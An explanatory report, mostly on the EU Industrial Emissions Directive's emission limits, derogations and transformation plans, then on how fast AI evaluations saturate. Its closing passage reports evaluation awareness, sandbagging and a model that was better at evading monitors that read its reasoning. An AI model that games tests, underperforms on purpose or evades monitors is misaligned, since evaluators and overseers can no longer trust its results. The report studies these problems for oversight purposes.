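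A wrong prediction had no legal consequences in 2012, because a plant gained nothing by choosing a technique from the list. If Article 27c, which can give such a plant more time, had existed then, and the conclusions had contained emission levels for top gas recycling, a steelworks could have used the technique to justify waiting until March 2018 instead of March 2016. The requirement for data from normal operation makes such a mistake less likely. Nobody was running top gas recycling commercially, so there would have been no such data. The requirement will also keep emission levels for the most novel techniques out of the conclusions until someone has built a plant and run it for a year or more.

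## Emission limits at the strictest achievable level

Once the 2024 rule on emission limits applies to a plant, the authority must set the strictest limit within the published range that the plant can achieve. The rule concerns techniques that the BAT conclusions already cover, and operators cannot opt out of it. Emission levels for emerging techniques, by contrast, affect a permit only if the operator chooses to use such a technique.

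### How many limits are at the lax end

The Dublin incinerator's NOx limit, at the top of the range, was typical. In its 2020 evaluation, the European Commission found that authorities had mostly set limits at the least strict level. In permits sampled from specific sectors, only about 15% of limits were stricter. Some member states had written the least strict level into national guidance or general binding rules.

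The European Commission gave a similar figure in its 2022 impact assessment, with 75% to 85% of limits at or above the upper end of the range. That figure comes from a draft study by the consultancy Eunomia of permits in several sectors. The permits were hard to obtain, and authorities had drafted them in very different ways.

An earlier Eunomia study, from 2019, shows the pattern in more detail. It covered permits for 117 cement plants and 24 electric arc furnaces. The European Commission reproduced the results, and these are the main ones for cement, in milligrams per cubic metre:

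| Pollutant | Range | Limits examined | Above the range | Within the range | At the strict end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust, kiln | <10–20 | 74 | 7 | 48 | 19 |
| Dust, cooling and milling | <10–20 | 69 | 10 | 43 | 16 |
| NOx, preheater kilns | <200–450 | 91 | 50 | 31 | 10 |
| Ammonia | <30–50 | 74 | 16 | 42 | 16 |
| Sulphur dioxide | <50–400 | 95 | 8 | 62 | 25 |

With dioxins and five kilns of another type included, 18% of the limits were at the strict, lower end of the range, 64% were elsewhere in the range and 18% were above it. The Commission describes the 64% as limits at the upper end, but the column it took them from seems to include every limit that meets the upper end but not the lower one, so some may be in the middle. The sample is therefore better evidence that few limits are at the strict end than that all the rest are at the lax end.

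The percentages are shares of limits, not of plants, and a kiln with a limit of 450 may emit much less. The Commission therefore went too far when it inferred that 82% of cement plants would have to change their practices to comply with the strict end. The 50 high NOx limits are not necessarily derogations either, since all of them comply with the separate limit for kilns that burn waste.

The arc furnace permits add little evidence, because only one of the nine emission levels examined was a range, and it applied to five furnaces. Four of those five had limits at the strict end. A more detailed study of the 2012 steel conclusions found no plant with limits at the strict end, and estimated that the conclusions had affected only about 20% of the sector's processes. That estimate is uncertain, but it fits the general picture, since most plants can meet a limit at the lax end without changing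 anything.

### What Article 15(3) requires

Before the 2024 directive, authorities only had to keep a plant's emissions within the range. According to the directive's recital 29, many chose the least strict end "without considering the potential of a given installation to achieve lower emission levels". The European Union rewrote Article 15(3) to make authorities consider that potential.

The operator must now assess the entire range, including whether its plant could meet the strictest end. It must also demonstrate "the best overall performance that the installation can achieve" when it applies BAT as described in the conclusions. The authority uses this assessment to set the strictest achievable limit.

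In its 2022 impact assessment, the European Commission examined a measure with a clearer burden of proof. The strictest end of the range would have been the starting point, and an operator that wanted a higher limit would have had to satisfy the authority that BAT did not allow a lower one. The final article doesn't name a starting point, but Recital 29 keeps most of the idea by calling for the best possible performance "unless the operator demonstrates" that BAT allows only a less strict limit. An operator with a weak assessment should therefore receive the strictest limit. But because these words are only in a recital, the operator could argue in court that the authority has to show what is achievable.

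The operator also knows its plant far better than the authority does, and the quality of its assessment may depend on how much it spends. The Commission estimated that the measure it examined would add about €8 million a year to operators' paperwork costs. It assumed that each permit review, which costs an operator about €14,000, would cost 10% more. That leaves €1,400 to analyse the feasibility of meeting the strictest end of the range for what may be a dozen pollutants. Unless the estimate is much too low, many assessments will be superficial.

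The assessment must also consider cross-media effects. A plant may be able to reach the strict end of the range for either of two pollutants but not for both at once. The words "overall performance" then allow the authority to accept a higher limit for one of them. The directive does not specify how much weight to give each pollutant.

The authority can express the limit under the same measuring conditions as the BAT-AEL and over the same or a shorter averaging period. It can instead choose a different value, period or conditions, but then it must check the monitoring results at least once a year to make sure that emissions stayed within the BAT-AELs.

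In countries that use general binding rules, the member state does the analysis instead of the operator. It groups plants by the characteristics that determine how low their emissions can go, and sets the strictest achievable limit for each group. If a group is so broad that it includes both modern kilns and kilns from the 1970s, the state has to choose between a limit that the old kilns cannot meet and one that the modern kilns can easily meet.

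### A cement kiln as a worked example

In a preheater kiln, hot exhaust gas warms the raw material before it enters the kiln. The BAT-AEL for NOx from such kilns is the <200–450 in the table above. Suppose that an existing kiln has a limit of 450, injects ammonia to reduce NOx, and releases 2 billion cubic metres of exhaust gas a year. The operator examines its options, with these invented results in milligrams per cubic metre:

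| Option | Lowest NOx limit the kiln could meet | Ammonia leaving the stack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present equipment | 450 | 25 | Within the range, but not the kiln's best |
| Better injection points and more ammonia | 300 | 45 | Achievable |
| Still more ammonia | 240 | 65 | Exceeds the ammonia range, which ends at 50 |
| Catalyst | 200 | 10 | No room for the equipment |

On this evidence, the authority would set a limit of 300. The third option has a cross-media effect, since it would cut NOx further only by releasing too much ammonia. The authority should check most carefully the claim that there is no room for a catalyst, because if there were room, the limit would be 200.

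The kiln's annual emissions in tonnes are:

emissions = concentration (mg/m³) × gas volume (m³) / 1,000,000,000

If the kiln ran at its limit all year, its emissions would fall from 900 tonnes to 600. But most plants stay some way below their limits. If this one averaged 400 milligrams before the change and 270 after it, the new limit would cut emissions by 260 tonnes a year. If it already averaged 270, the limit would not cut emissions, though it would stop the kiln from getting worse.

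Before the reform, authorities in different countries could set different limits for the same kiln. Dutch authorities used performance data from 30 reference plants to set limits for existing plants at 30% above the strict end of the range, and the operator had to show why it could not comply. Flemish authorities used the upper end of the range by default.

| Basis for the limit | Limit (mg/m³) | Emissions at the limit (tonnes a year) |
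|---|---|---|
| Upper end, as in Flanders | 450 | 900 |
| The operator's assessment | 300 | 600 |
| 30% above the strict end, as in the Netherlands | 260 | 520 |
| Strict end | 200 | 400 |

The Dutch method needs less discussion of each limit because it gives a number before the operator submits anything. In this example, the operator would have to justify only the difference between 260 and 300.

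### Derogations above the range

An operator that wants a limit of 300 instead of 200 doesn't need a derogation, because both values are within the range. It needs one only for a limit above 450. Article 15(5) allows such a limit only if the cost of meeting the BAT-AEL is disproportionate to the environmental benefit because of the plant or its site.

A new annex sets out how to make this comparison. In simplified form, a derogation is possible if:

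C > m × B

Here C is the net cost of complying, B is the monetary value of the environmental benefit, and m is the margin by which costs must exceed benefits. C covers investment, operating and financing costs, minus any savings from the technique. It excludes wider social and economic costs, so an argument about regional jobs, like the one Italy made over Taranto, would not count.

The annex requires a margin but does not specify its size. A plant with a cost of €3 million and a benefit of €2 million would qualify if the cost had to exceed 1.2 times the benefit, but not if it had to exceed twice the benefit. The Commission has to adopt a standard method for the comparison, but Article 15(5) sets no deadline for this.

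Even with a derogation, the plant may not exceed the fixed limits in the directive's annexes or cause significant pollution. The authority must refuse any derogation that could put an environmental quality standard at risk. If it grants one, it must give its reasons in an annex to the permit and reassess the derogation every four years, or sooner if it reviews the permit. Derogations granted before 1 July 2026 stay valid until their first reassessment, which is due by July 2030.

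Article 15(7) adds a separate derogation for crises, such as a severe shortage of energy or essential materials. It lasts up to three months, and the authority can extend it once by up to three more.

Derogations contribute much less to the problem than lax limits do. According to the European Commission's evaluation, fifteen member states had granted them to 82 of about 780 steel and glass plants, or just over 10%, and many concerned a single BAT conclusion. The Commission had no evidence of widespread unlawful use.

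### When the duty reaches existing plants

For plants that the IED already covered, the duty to set the strictest achievable limits starts when the authority updates the permit after new BAT conclusions or reopens it early under Article 21(5), and on 1 September 2036 at the latest. Ceramics will probably be the first sector with new conclusions, and by the transposition deadline no country had given notice that it had fully transposed the 2024 directive. In late 2026 the duty therefore applies to few existing plants, if any.

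The 2036 date is likely to matter most for the cement kiln in the example. The cement conclusions date from 2013, and in September 2026 EU-BRITE listed no review of them under way. If one began in 2027 and took the median six years, the four-year period would end in 2037, so the kiln could keep its limit of 450 until September 2036. The delay from December 2026 would add about 2,500 tonnes of avoidable NOx, at 260 tonnes a year.

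The stricter conditions for derogations also take effect when a plant gets a permit for a substantial change, but the transitional rule for Article 15(3) leaves this trigger out. An operator could therefore make a substantial change to a plant in 2028 and still get a limit at the lax end of the range.

The rule may even cover new plants. The neighbouring provisions apply only to plants that were already running, or had applied for a permit, before July 2026, but the provision on Article 15(3) covers any installation carrying out activities that the IED already covered. On a literal reading, a steelworks that gets its first permit in 2028 would not face the strictest-limit duty until the new steel conclusions appear. A court might well read the provision more narrowly, because exempting new plants would defeat much of the duty's purpose: they can adapt their design to a strict limit at the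 lowest cost.

### What "achievable" means

Industry strongly opposed the rule, and small and medium-sized companies asked for a range of flexibility. EURACOAL (2022), the European coal industry's association, objected that the Commission's proposal gave the strict end "an entirely new and overriding importance". Working groups had not expected this when they agreed the existing ranges. EURACOAL wanted the Seville process changed and all BREFs reassessed before any such rule took effect.

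This objection has some force. As long as authorities based limits on the lenient end of the range, companies had little reason to dispute the strict end, so working groups may have examined it less closely. In some cases, the strict end could reflect a few plants with unusually easy raw materials. EURACOAL also feared that any limit above the strict end would require an exceptional derogation, but legislators ruled that out in recital 29.

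Environmental groups emphasise the duty to examine the whole range. The European Environmental Bureau's *EEB proposals for the BREF process reform* (2024) welcomed the new text as a clarification that explicitly requires operators and authorities to do so. On this reading, a plant can achieve the strict end of the range unless something particular to that plant prevents it, because other plants in the sector have already reached it with BAT.

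The main dispute is likely to be about costs. Article 15(3) mentions feasibility and cross-media effects but not costs, whereas Article 15(5) makes costs the central test for a derogation. This suggests that an operator cannot justify a higher limit within the range on cost alone. BAT must already be economically viable for the sector, though not necessarily for each plant.

In 2022, the European Commission expected operators to argue that a strict limit costs more than it is worth. It concluded from interviews with national ministries that most operators would rather submit evidence for this than change their production. Dutch authorities already accepted this argument. The directive provides for a standard method of weighing costs in derogations but not in assessments under Article 15(3), so each country may define "achievable" differently.

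Until national laws settle the question, earlier national practice is the best guide to how the readings will diverge. The Dutch approach is close to the environmental groups' reading because it starts near the strict end and leaves the operator to object. Flanders would have to change more. Its authorities looked at lower values when they reassessed permits, but the government told the Commission that, for political reasons, it did not consider the strict end. An official at Sweden's environmental protection agency said that starting from the strict end would require a significant overhaul of Swedish permitting, which bases permits primarily on the best available technology and only secondarily on the IED's limits.

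In the survey for the European Commission's evaluation, 91% of industry respondents said that member states differed significantly in how they applied BAT. If "achievable" keeps several meanings, the new rule could widen those differences.

### Tighter limits from old ranges

One clear advantage of the rule is that it can tighten limits without waiting for a new document. The kiln's limit fell by a third within a range that dates from 2013, while the 2019 incineration conclusions lowered Dublin's NOx limit by a tenth. Other sectors have similar room for tighter limits. For glass, for example, the strict end of most ranges is 40% to 80% below the lax end.

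The European Commission estimated the possible gains from reducing NOx emissions in five sectors, including cement, glass and power plants. It assumed that the measure it examined would lead 10% of plants to invest at least €0.5 million each, and put the total at €210 million a year. This is probably a one-off cost, since it equals a single investment by 420 plants. The Commission estimated the health and environmental benefits at €860 million to €2.8 billion a year. These benefits would exceed the costs even if the Commission had overestimated them fourfold.

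The transitional dates remove most of this advantage until 2036. The rule usually doesn't apply to an existing plant until there are new BAT conclusions, although it would work with the old ones. If legislators had required authorities to apply it by 2030, for example, cement and glass plants could have had tighter limits years before their next review.

The rule also cannot require a limit below the range. A kiln that could reach 120 milligrams with a newer technique still meets Article 15(3) with a limit of 200. The operator only has to assess BAT "as described in BAT conclusions", so it can leave out newer techniques. An authority that wants a lower limit must use its optional power under Article 14(4).

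How much this matters depends on how old the evidence behind the range is, and it can be up to 16 years old even if the Commission keeps to its eight-year cycle. As techniques become cheaper and more plants can reach the strict end of the range, the rule will put more limits there. Limits already at the strict end can't be tightened further under the rule until the Commission publishes a new range.

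Old documents also make the assessment harder. Recital 29 calls for BAT conclusions to explain which circumstances allow a plant to reach the lower part of a range, but working groups wrote the existing conclusions before this was expected. In September 2036, authorities may have to decide what is achievable for thousands of plants, in many cases without that guidance.

Companies and environmental groups now have more reason to disagree in the working group over the strict end of new ranges, because it affects what companies have to pay for. The working group may need to define more types of plant, each with its own range and supporting data. That would make limits fairer and easier to set, but it would also add work to reviews that now have to finish within four years.

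## Transformation plans and extra time for rebuilding a plant

BREFs record what plants have already achieved, but the 2024 revision also requires each operator to write a transformation plan setting out how it will make its plants clean, circular and climate-neutral between 2030 and 2050. The revision also lets authorities give an operator that is rebuilding a plant up to eight years, instead of the usual four, to comply with new BAT conclusions. As of late 2026, EU legislators seem likely to abolish the plans before any operator has to write one, but keep the extra time.

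### What operators have to plan

The transformation plan is part of a plant's environmental management system (EMS), which Article 14a of the European Union directive makes compulsory. The EMS must contain objectives for waste, resource use and hazardous substances, and indicators to measure progress. It must also include an inventory of hazardous chemicals, an assessment of their risks and an analysis of safer substitutes. Operators have until 1 July 2027 to put the system in place and have an external auditor check it. Further audits follow at least every three years, and operators must publish the relevant parts of the EMS online.

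Article 27d sets separate dates for the transformation plan:

| Plants | Plan due | Audit due |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, metals, minerals, chemicals, pulp and paper | 30 June 2030 | 30 June 2031 |
| Other sectors, such as waste, food and textiles | At the permit review after BAT conclusions published after 1 January 2030 | A year after that review |

Legislators put the energy-intensive sectors first, and other sectors could start very late. If a review of the waste incineration conclusions began in 2027 and took the median six years, existing incinerators would have until 2037 to complete their permit reviews. Some operators would then be writing a plan for 2030 to 2050 when a third of that period had already passed.

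The directive describes a transformation plan's content only in general terms and leaves the details to a delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts itself and that Parliament or the Council can block. One plan can cover several plants that belong to the same company and are in the same member state. An operator can also refer to documents it has prepared under other EU laws. The operator must publish the plan, any updates and the audit result.

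The plans are not binding. Recital 41 calls them "indicative documents", and the auditor, whom the operator hires, checks only that they contain the minimum information. An operator could pass the audit with a plan to replace a kiln by 2040 and still be running the old kiln in 2045 without breaching Article 27d.

Even so, the plans could help EU-BRITE, the bureau in Seville. It had to survey the steel working group about planned closures, but published plans would give it that information for every energy-intensive sector. Working groups would also see which techniques to expect, and suppliers of hydrogen and electricity could use the plans to see where demand will grow.

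The timing is poor for steel, however, because the working group has until March 2030 to hold its final meeting and the first plans are due only three months later.

### Up to eight years to comply

The plans have one direct effect on permits. Under Article 27e, an operator whose plan includes a "deep industrial transformation" can ask for more time. According to recital 30, this means a major change in design or technology, or the replacement of a plant, that requires substantial investment. The operator can use either BAT or emerging techniques. The authority has two options:

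| | Rebuilding a plant | Closing a plant and replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority may do | Extend the compliance period to a maximum of eight years | Leave the old permit as it is |
| Time limit | Eight years in total | New plant complete within eight years of the BAT conclusions |
| What the permit must describe | The transformation, the emission levels and resource efficiency it will achieve, a timeline and milestones | The closure plan, a timeline and milestones |
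| Reports from the operator | Every year | Every year |

In both cases the authority must make sure the plant causes no significant pollution in the meantime. Article 18 on environmental quality standards still applies, so a plant in a town with polluted air may need stricter limits during the extra years. Member states must tell the Commission at least once a year which plants have received extra time.

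Under the second option, a coke plant would not have to buy new equipment a year before it closes. But the article applies only where a new installation replaces the old one. On a literal reading, a company that closes its plant without replacing it does not qualify, although closure would cut the site's emissions the most.

Article 27e does not specify what happens if the operator misses a milestone. Since the timeline is in the permit, a delay would probably breach the permit, and the authority could impose penalties. The authority would face a harder decision if the new plant were only half built in the eighth year. It would have to enforce the new limits on the old plant, perhaps by closing it, or look for a way to postpone them, as Italy did at Taranto. Article 27e does not allow a ninth year, and the EU court's Taranto judgment could rule out further extensions.

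### A blast furnace with and without the extra time

Suppose that new steel conclusions come out in April 2031. Existing plants would normally have to comply by April 2035, or by April 2039 with the full extension. A company runs an old blast furnace, with its coke ovens and sinter plant, that emits 1,000 tonnes of dust a year. New filters would reduce this to 700 tonnes. Replacing everything with hydrogen-based direct reduction and an electric furnace would reduce it to 200. With these invented figures, the works would emit the following amounts in the 15 years from April 2035:

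| What the company does | Calculation | Dust (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the furnace by 2035 | 15 × 200 | 3,000 |
| Fits filters by 2035, replaces the furnace in 2039 | 4 × 700 + 11 × 200 | 5,000 |
| Gets extra time, replaces the furnace in 2039 | 4 × 1,000 + 11 × 200 | 6,200 |
| Fits filters by 2035, keeps the furnace | 15 × 700 | 10,500 |
| Gets extra time, cancels the project, fits filters in 2039 | 4 × 1,000 + 11 × 700 | 11,700 |

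Whether the extension reduces dust depends on what the company would have done without it. After paying for filters, the company might have kept its old furnace running until it recovered the money. In that case, the extension avoids 4,300 tonnes of dust by letting the company spend the money on the new plant instead. If the company would have replaced the furnace in 2039 anyway, the extension adds 1,200 tonnes. If it could have finished the new plant by 2035, the extension adds 3,200 tonnes.

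The authority also has to judge whether the company will really build the new plant. Let p be the probability that it does, and suppose that without extra time it would fit filters and keep the furnace. Extra time then lowers expected emissions if:

6,200 × p + 11,700 × (1 − p) < 10,500

This is true when p is above about 22%. An authority could therefore reasonably support a fairly risky project if the old furnace really would have stayed. But the company has an obvious reason to claim that the furnace would have stayed, and Article 27e does not require it to prove this.

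Carbon dioxide strengthens the case for the extension, because dust filters do not reduce it. If the furnace emits 8 million tonnes a year, keeping it until 2050 would add 120 million tonnes. Replacing it in 2039 would limit this to 32 million, plus whatever the new process emits. But the climate benefit is spread across the world, while people living next to the works breathe the extra dust for four years.

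During those years, the plant's permit could still be based on the 2012 conclusions. By April 2039, most of the evidence behind them would be at least 28 years old. The duty to set the strictest achievable limits will apply to existing plants from 1 September 2036 at the latest, but it is less clear whether it would end the extension early.

### The proposal to delete the plans

On 10 December 2025, the Commission published Omnibus VIII, a set of six proposals to simplify EU environmental law. In EU usage, an omnibus is a package that amends several laws at once. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) deals with the IED and would repeal the duty to write transformation plans. It came 17 months after the 2024 revision appeared in the Official Journal.

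The ambassadors of the member states agreed their position on 24 June 2026. It is set out in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), which also deletes the plans. The main differences are:

| Subject | Law in force | Commission's proposal | Council's mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation plans | First ones due by 30 June 2030 | Deleted | Deleted |
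| Extra time under Article 27e | Only for changes set out in a plan | Probably kept without the plan | Kept without the plan |
| Deadline for the EMS | 1 July 2027 | 2030 | 1 July 2030 |
| External audits of the EMS | At least every three years | Deleted | Deleted, but countries may require them for some systems |
| Inventory of hazardous chemicals | Part of the EMS | Deleted | Kept in a narrower form |

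Governments wanted to keep some of what the Commission proposed to remove. Under a new Article 14b, operators would still have to list the most harmful substances their plants are likely to emit in significant quantities, assess the risks and look for substitutes. They would keep the results available for the authority but would not have to publish them. The Council did not try to keep a shorter version of the transformation plan.

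It changed Article 27e only by removing the references to a plan, so the three conditions for each option remain. The Commission had probably already proposed this change, because it has an ordinary number, while the Council gave its own insertions numbers such as 1a and 3a.

Extra time would therefore work much as before. The permit would still have to describe the project, and authorities must publish permits online. Unlike the plan, the permit also binds the operator. The public would mainly lose information about plants that never ask for extra time, including those whose operators intend to change nothing.

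The Commission was due to adopt the delegated act on the plans' content by 30 June 2026. Six days earlier, the ambassadors had agreed to abolish its power to do so. The Commission had little reason to meet the deadline because it had itself proposed dropping the plans. The act matters because auditors have to check the plans against it. If negotiators keep the plans and the Commission still has to write the act in 2027, operators will have about three years to prepare instead of the four that legislators intended.

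#### Changes that would make rebuilding easier

Other parts of the proposal are meant to help companies switch to cleaner processes. The IED covers the production of "pig iron or steel", and pig iron is what a blast furnace makes. Direct reduction produces a different kind of iron, so companies and authorities were unsure whether the law covers direct reduction plants. The European Commission wants to delete the word "pig", and the Council of the EU agrees. The change would bring these plants clearly under the IED and match the wording of the EU's carbon market rules.

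The Commission also wants to adapt limits that operators of new processes find hard to meet. Burning hydrogen produces no carbon dioxide but more nitrogen oxides (NOx) than burning natural gas. Combustion plants whose gas contains more than 20% hydrogen would no longer have to meet certain fixed NOx limits. In the Council's version, member states would have to ensure that such a plant emits no more NOx over a year than it would if it met the natural gas limits.

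A similar problem affects oxy-fuel combustion, in which a plant burns fuel in oxygen-enriched air to make the carbon dioxide easier to capture. The plant needs less air, so the same amount of pollution leaves in a smaller volume of gas. If the volume halves, the measured concentration doubles. Authorities would get more flexibility in judging whether these plants comply.

These changes would remove specific obstacles for companies that have already decided to rebuild. They would not show anyone which companies those are.

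### Savings, duplication and what the plans are worth

A Commission factsheet, *Environmental omnibus package* (2025), estimates that the whole package will save businesses €1 billion a year, including €170 million from the changes on industrial emissions, and will have "no significant environmental impact overall". The IED covers more than 75,000 plants and farms, so €170 million is an average of at most about €2,300 a year for each. The average for plants could be higher if farms account for little of the saving. The €170 million covers all the changes on industrial emissions, so it does not show what the transformation plans alone would cost.

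In *Simplification of administrative burdens in environmental legislation* (2026), Austria's Federal Economic Chamber (WKO) welcomed the simpler rules for environmental management systems. The case for dropping the audits, according to the European Commission, is that established schemes such as the EU's EMAS and the international standard ISO 14001 already require regular audits, and that companies had warned there are too few auditors. This case is weaker for plants outside those schemes, which is presumably why the Council would let member states require audits for them.

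For the transformation plans, the Commission's list of changes gives only the general aim of reducing administrative burden. Article 27d weakens one possible argument, that the plans duplicate the climate strategies large companies already report under EU sustainability reporting rules, because it lets operators refer to such documents instead of repeating them. A company that has already planned the future of each plant would have little to add, while one that has only a strategy for the whole group would have to produce information that does not yet exist, such as when a town's blast furnace will close.

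A better argument for dropping the plans is that they are weak. If operators can ignore what they have written, they may pay consultants for vague documents that satisfy an auditor and change nothing. Environmental groups saw this risk early. In Carbon Market Watch's *Omissions on an industrial scale* (2023), Boris Jankowiak of Climate Action Network Europe called the plans "a crucial step" but said Parliament's environment committee had only partly delivered, and criticised it for leaving the plans non-binding.

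Environmental groups now defend the plans they once found too weak, with some support from industry. The European Environmental Bureau (2026) published a joint statement in which industry and civil society organisations objected to deleting or weakening Article 27d. The signatories considered the 2024 compromise "sufficiently balanced" and did not want legislators to reopen it. In Greens/EFA's press release *Environmental Omnibus*, Jutta Paulus, who follows the file for the Greens in the European Parliament, called the proposals "an absolute step backwards". The group also argued that industry needs stable rules.

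The argument about stability is persuasive here because companies that prepared early for the 2024 rules may have wasted part of their effort, while those that waited lose nothing. If this happens often, companies will learn to wait, which slows down any environmental law with long deadlines.

Transformation plans would probably do little to make a reluctant operator invest, but they could help a working group learn about new techniques sooner. Most of that benefit could come from a much shorter document, such as a public list of each plant's main units with their expected closure dates and replacements. Neither the Commission nor the Council has proposed this.

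### The state of the negotiations

The changes become law only if both the Council and Parliament agree to them. The Commission and the Council want to delete the plans, so the plans will survive only if Parliament insists on keeping them.

Parliament's best-known demand is to remove livestock farming from the IED. It backed this in early September 2026, according to Agrodigital's *La ganadería europea evita la directiva de emisiones industriales* (2026). The Council of the EU wants much smaller changes, such as exempting organic poultry farms and no longer counting unweaned piglets when calculating a farm's size. A dispute over farms could delay the decision on transformation plans because both are in the same proposal.

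By mid-October the proposal was in trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission, according to *Simplification of some requirements and reduction of administrative burden* by BILL, an automated tracker of EU legislation. The negotiators had apparently not reached a deal by early December. The Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026) reports that they agreed on 1 December on a different proposal, which concerns small packaging producers.

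On 25 November, Parliament adopted its position on another part of the environmental package, faster environmental impact assessments, by 367 votes to 268, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*. The centre-right European People's Party won with the support of groups further to the right, against the Social Democrats and Greens. A similar majority would be unlikely to defend the transformation plans, although members may vote differently on industrial emissions.

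The negotiators have a reason to finish by mid-2027. If the new law is not in force by 1 July, operators in countries that have transposed the 2024 directive will need an audited EMS with a full chemicals inventory. They will have to compete for scarce auditors to meet requirements that the Commission and the Council want to abolish or reduce.

National governments already face infringement proceedings over the 2024 directive, but a parliament that transposed it now would have to write Article 27d into national law and might repeal that article a year later. Until the EU changes the directive, steelworks, cement plants and other energy-intensive plants have to produce their first transformation plans by 30 June 2030.

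## How fast AI evaluation methods change and how AI rules are updated

The 2012 steel conclusions are still in force, but within 11 to 18 months several well-known AI evaluations lost most of their value for comparing the strongest models. The EU's AI Act requires evaluation but doesn't name the tests, and it leaves it to developers, regulators and standards bodies to keep the methods current.

### How long an evaluation stays useful

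An evaluation can separate strong models only while they still fail some of its tasks. Once they all score near the top, a developer cannot tell a small improvement from a large one, and a tester can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill. Four evaluations reached roughly this point in the first half of 2026:

| Evaluation | Tasks | Released | Early score | Stopped separating strong models | Lifetime |
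|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Problems from hacking competitions | August 2024 | 17.5% | February 2026 | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bugs in real software | August 2024 | 33% | February 2026 | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules | March 2025 | Below 5% | February 2026 | 11 months |
| METR's time horizon suite | Software, machine learning and security tasks | March 2025 | 110 minutes | May 2026 | 14 months |

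The end dates involve some judgement. The date for Cybench is the month when the AI developer Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could solve almost every problem. The date for SWE-bench Verified is when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, stopped reporting scores. A Google model reached about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, and the organisers released a successor the following month. All four evaluations can still distinguish weaker models from one another.

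METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has the most detailed public record. It estimates how long human experts need for each task, then fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's "50% time horizon" as the task length at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work unattended.

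*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR enlarged the suite in early 2026, but Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was "nearly saturated" by March. Cotra put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

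A month later, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to base this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

### The doubling time and the interval between models

METR issued a new suite with longer tasks on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Earlier estimates of the doubling time were longer. The original paper found about seven months since 2019,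 and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later METR estimate of 129 days for the period after 2023.

The doubling time allows a rough estimate of how long a suite will last. Let h be the best model's horizon when testing starts, H the longest horizon the suite can measure reliably, and D the doubling time. Then:

useful life = D × log₂(H / h)

With h at 110 minutes and H at 16 hours, H is 8.7 times h, or 3.1 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, the suite should last about 13 months. METR published o3's result on 16 April 2025 and the warning almost 13 months later. The match is partly luck, since METR enlarged the suite in between, but it shows that the pace of progress is enough to explain the short life of these tests, even if they are well designed.

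Longer tasks extend a suite's useful life only slowly. To last twice as long, the suite would have needed tasks of about 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. METR would have had to pay several experts to attempt each task, or estimate how long it would take them. Faisal reports that human completion times in METR's new suite are mainly estimates.

Outside analysts agree more about the trend than about individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, while individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that doublings are not all equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier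 for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The formula therefore works better for long tasks than for short ones.

Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts exaggerate what models can do at work. Using company data on real tasks and an 80% success rate, Naam found that estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon at Google. This is a strong argument against using the chart to predict the automation of whole jobs. It matters less for how long an evaluation stays useful, because a test made of self-contained tasks with checkable answers stops being useful when models master that kind of task, regardless of how they perform at work.

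Developers also release new models faster than most test suites can follow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document in which the company reports its safety tests of the model, is dated 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed 75 days later, on 17 November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by about 60% in 75 days.

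Running an existing test is fast enough for this schedule. METR needs at least one to two weeks to launch each task six times, restart failed runs and have people check suspicious successes. Building a harder test takes longer and still needs people. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, but none of the results was good enough to use. The best attempt, by Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it, so building tests may come to depend less on people.

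The pace could also rise further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November estimate for Anthropic that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. More than half of the acceleration probably comes from AI systems doing AI research.

### Models that recognise a test

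Making the tasks harder cannot fix an evaluation that gives misleading results. The most serious cause of misleading results is evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, a good result is weak evidence of safety. It could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately failing tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

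Developers treat this as a current problem in their own documents. OpenAI's September system card has separate sections on "metagaming" in evaluations and in training. Metagaming roughly means reasoning about the test or its scoring instead of the task. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the November card reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

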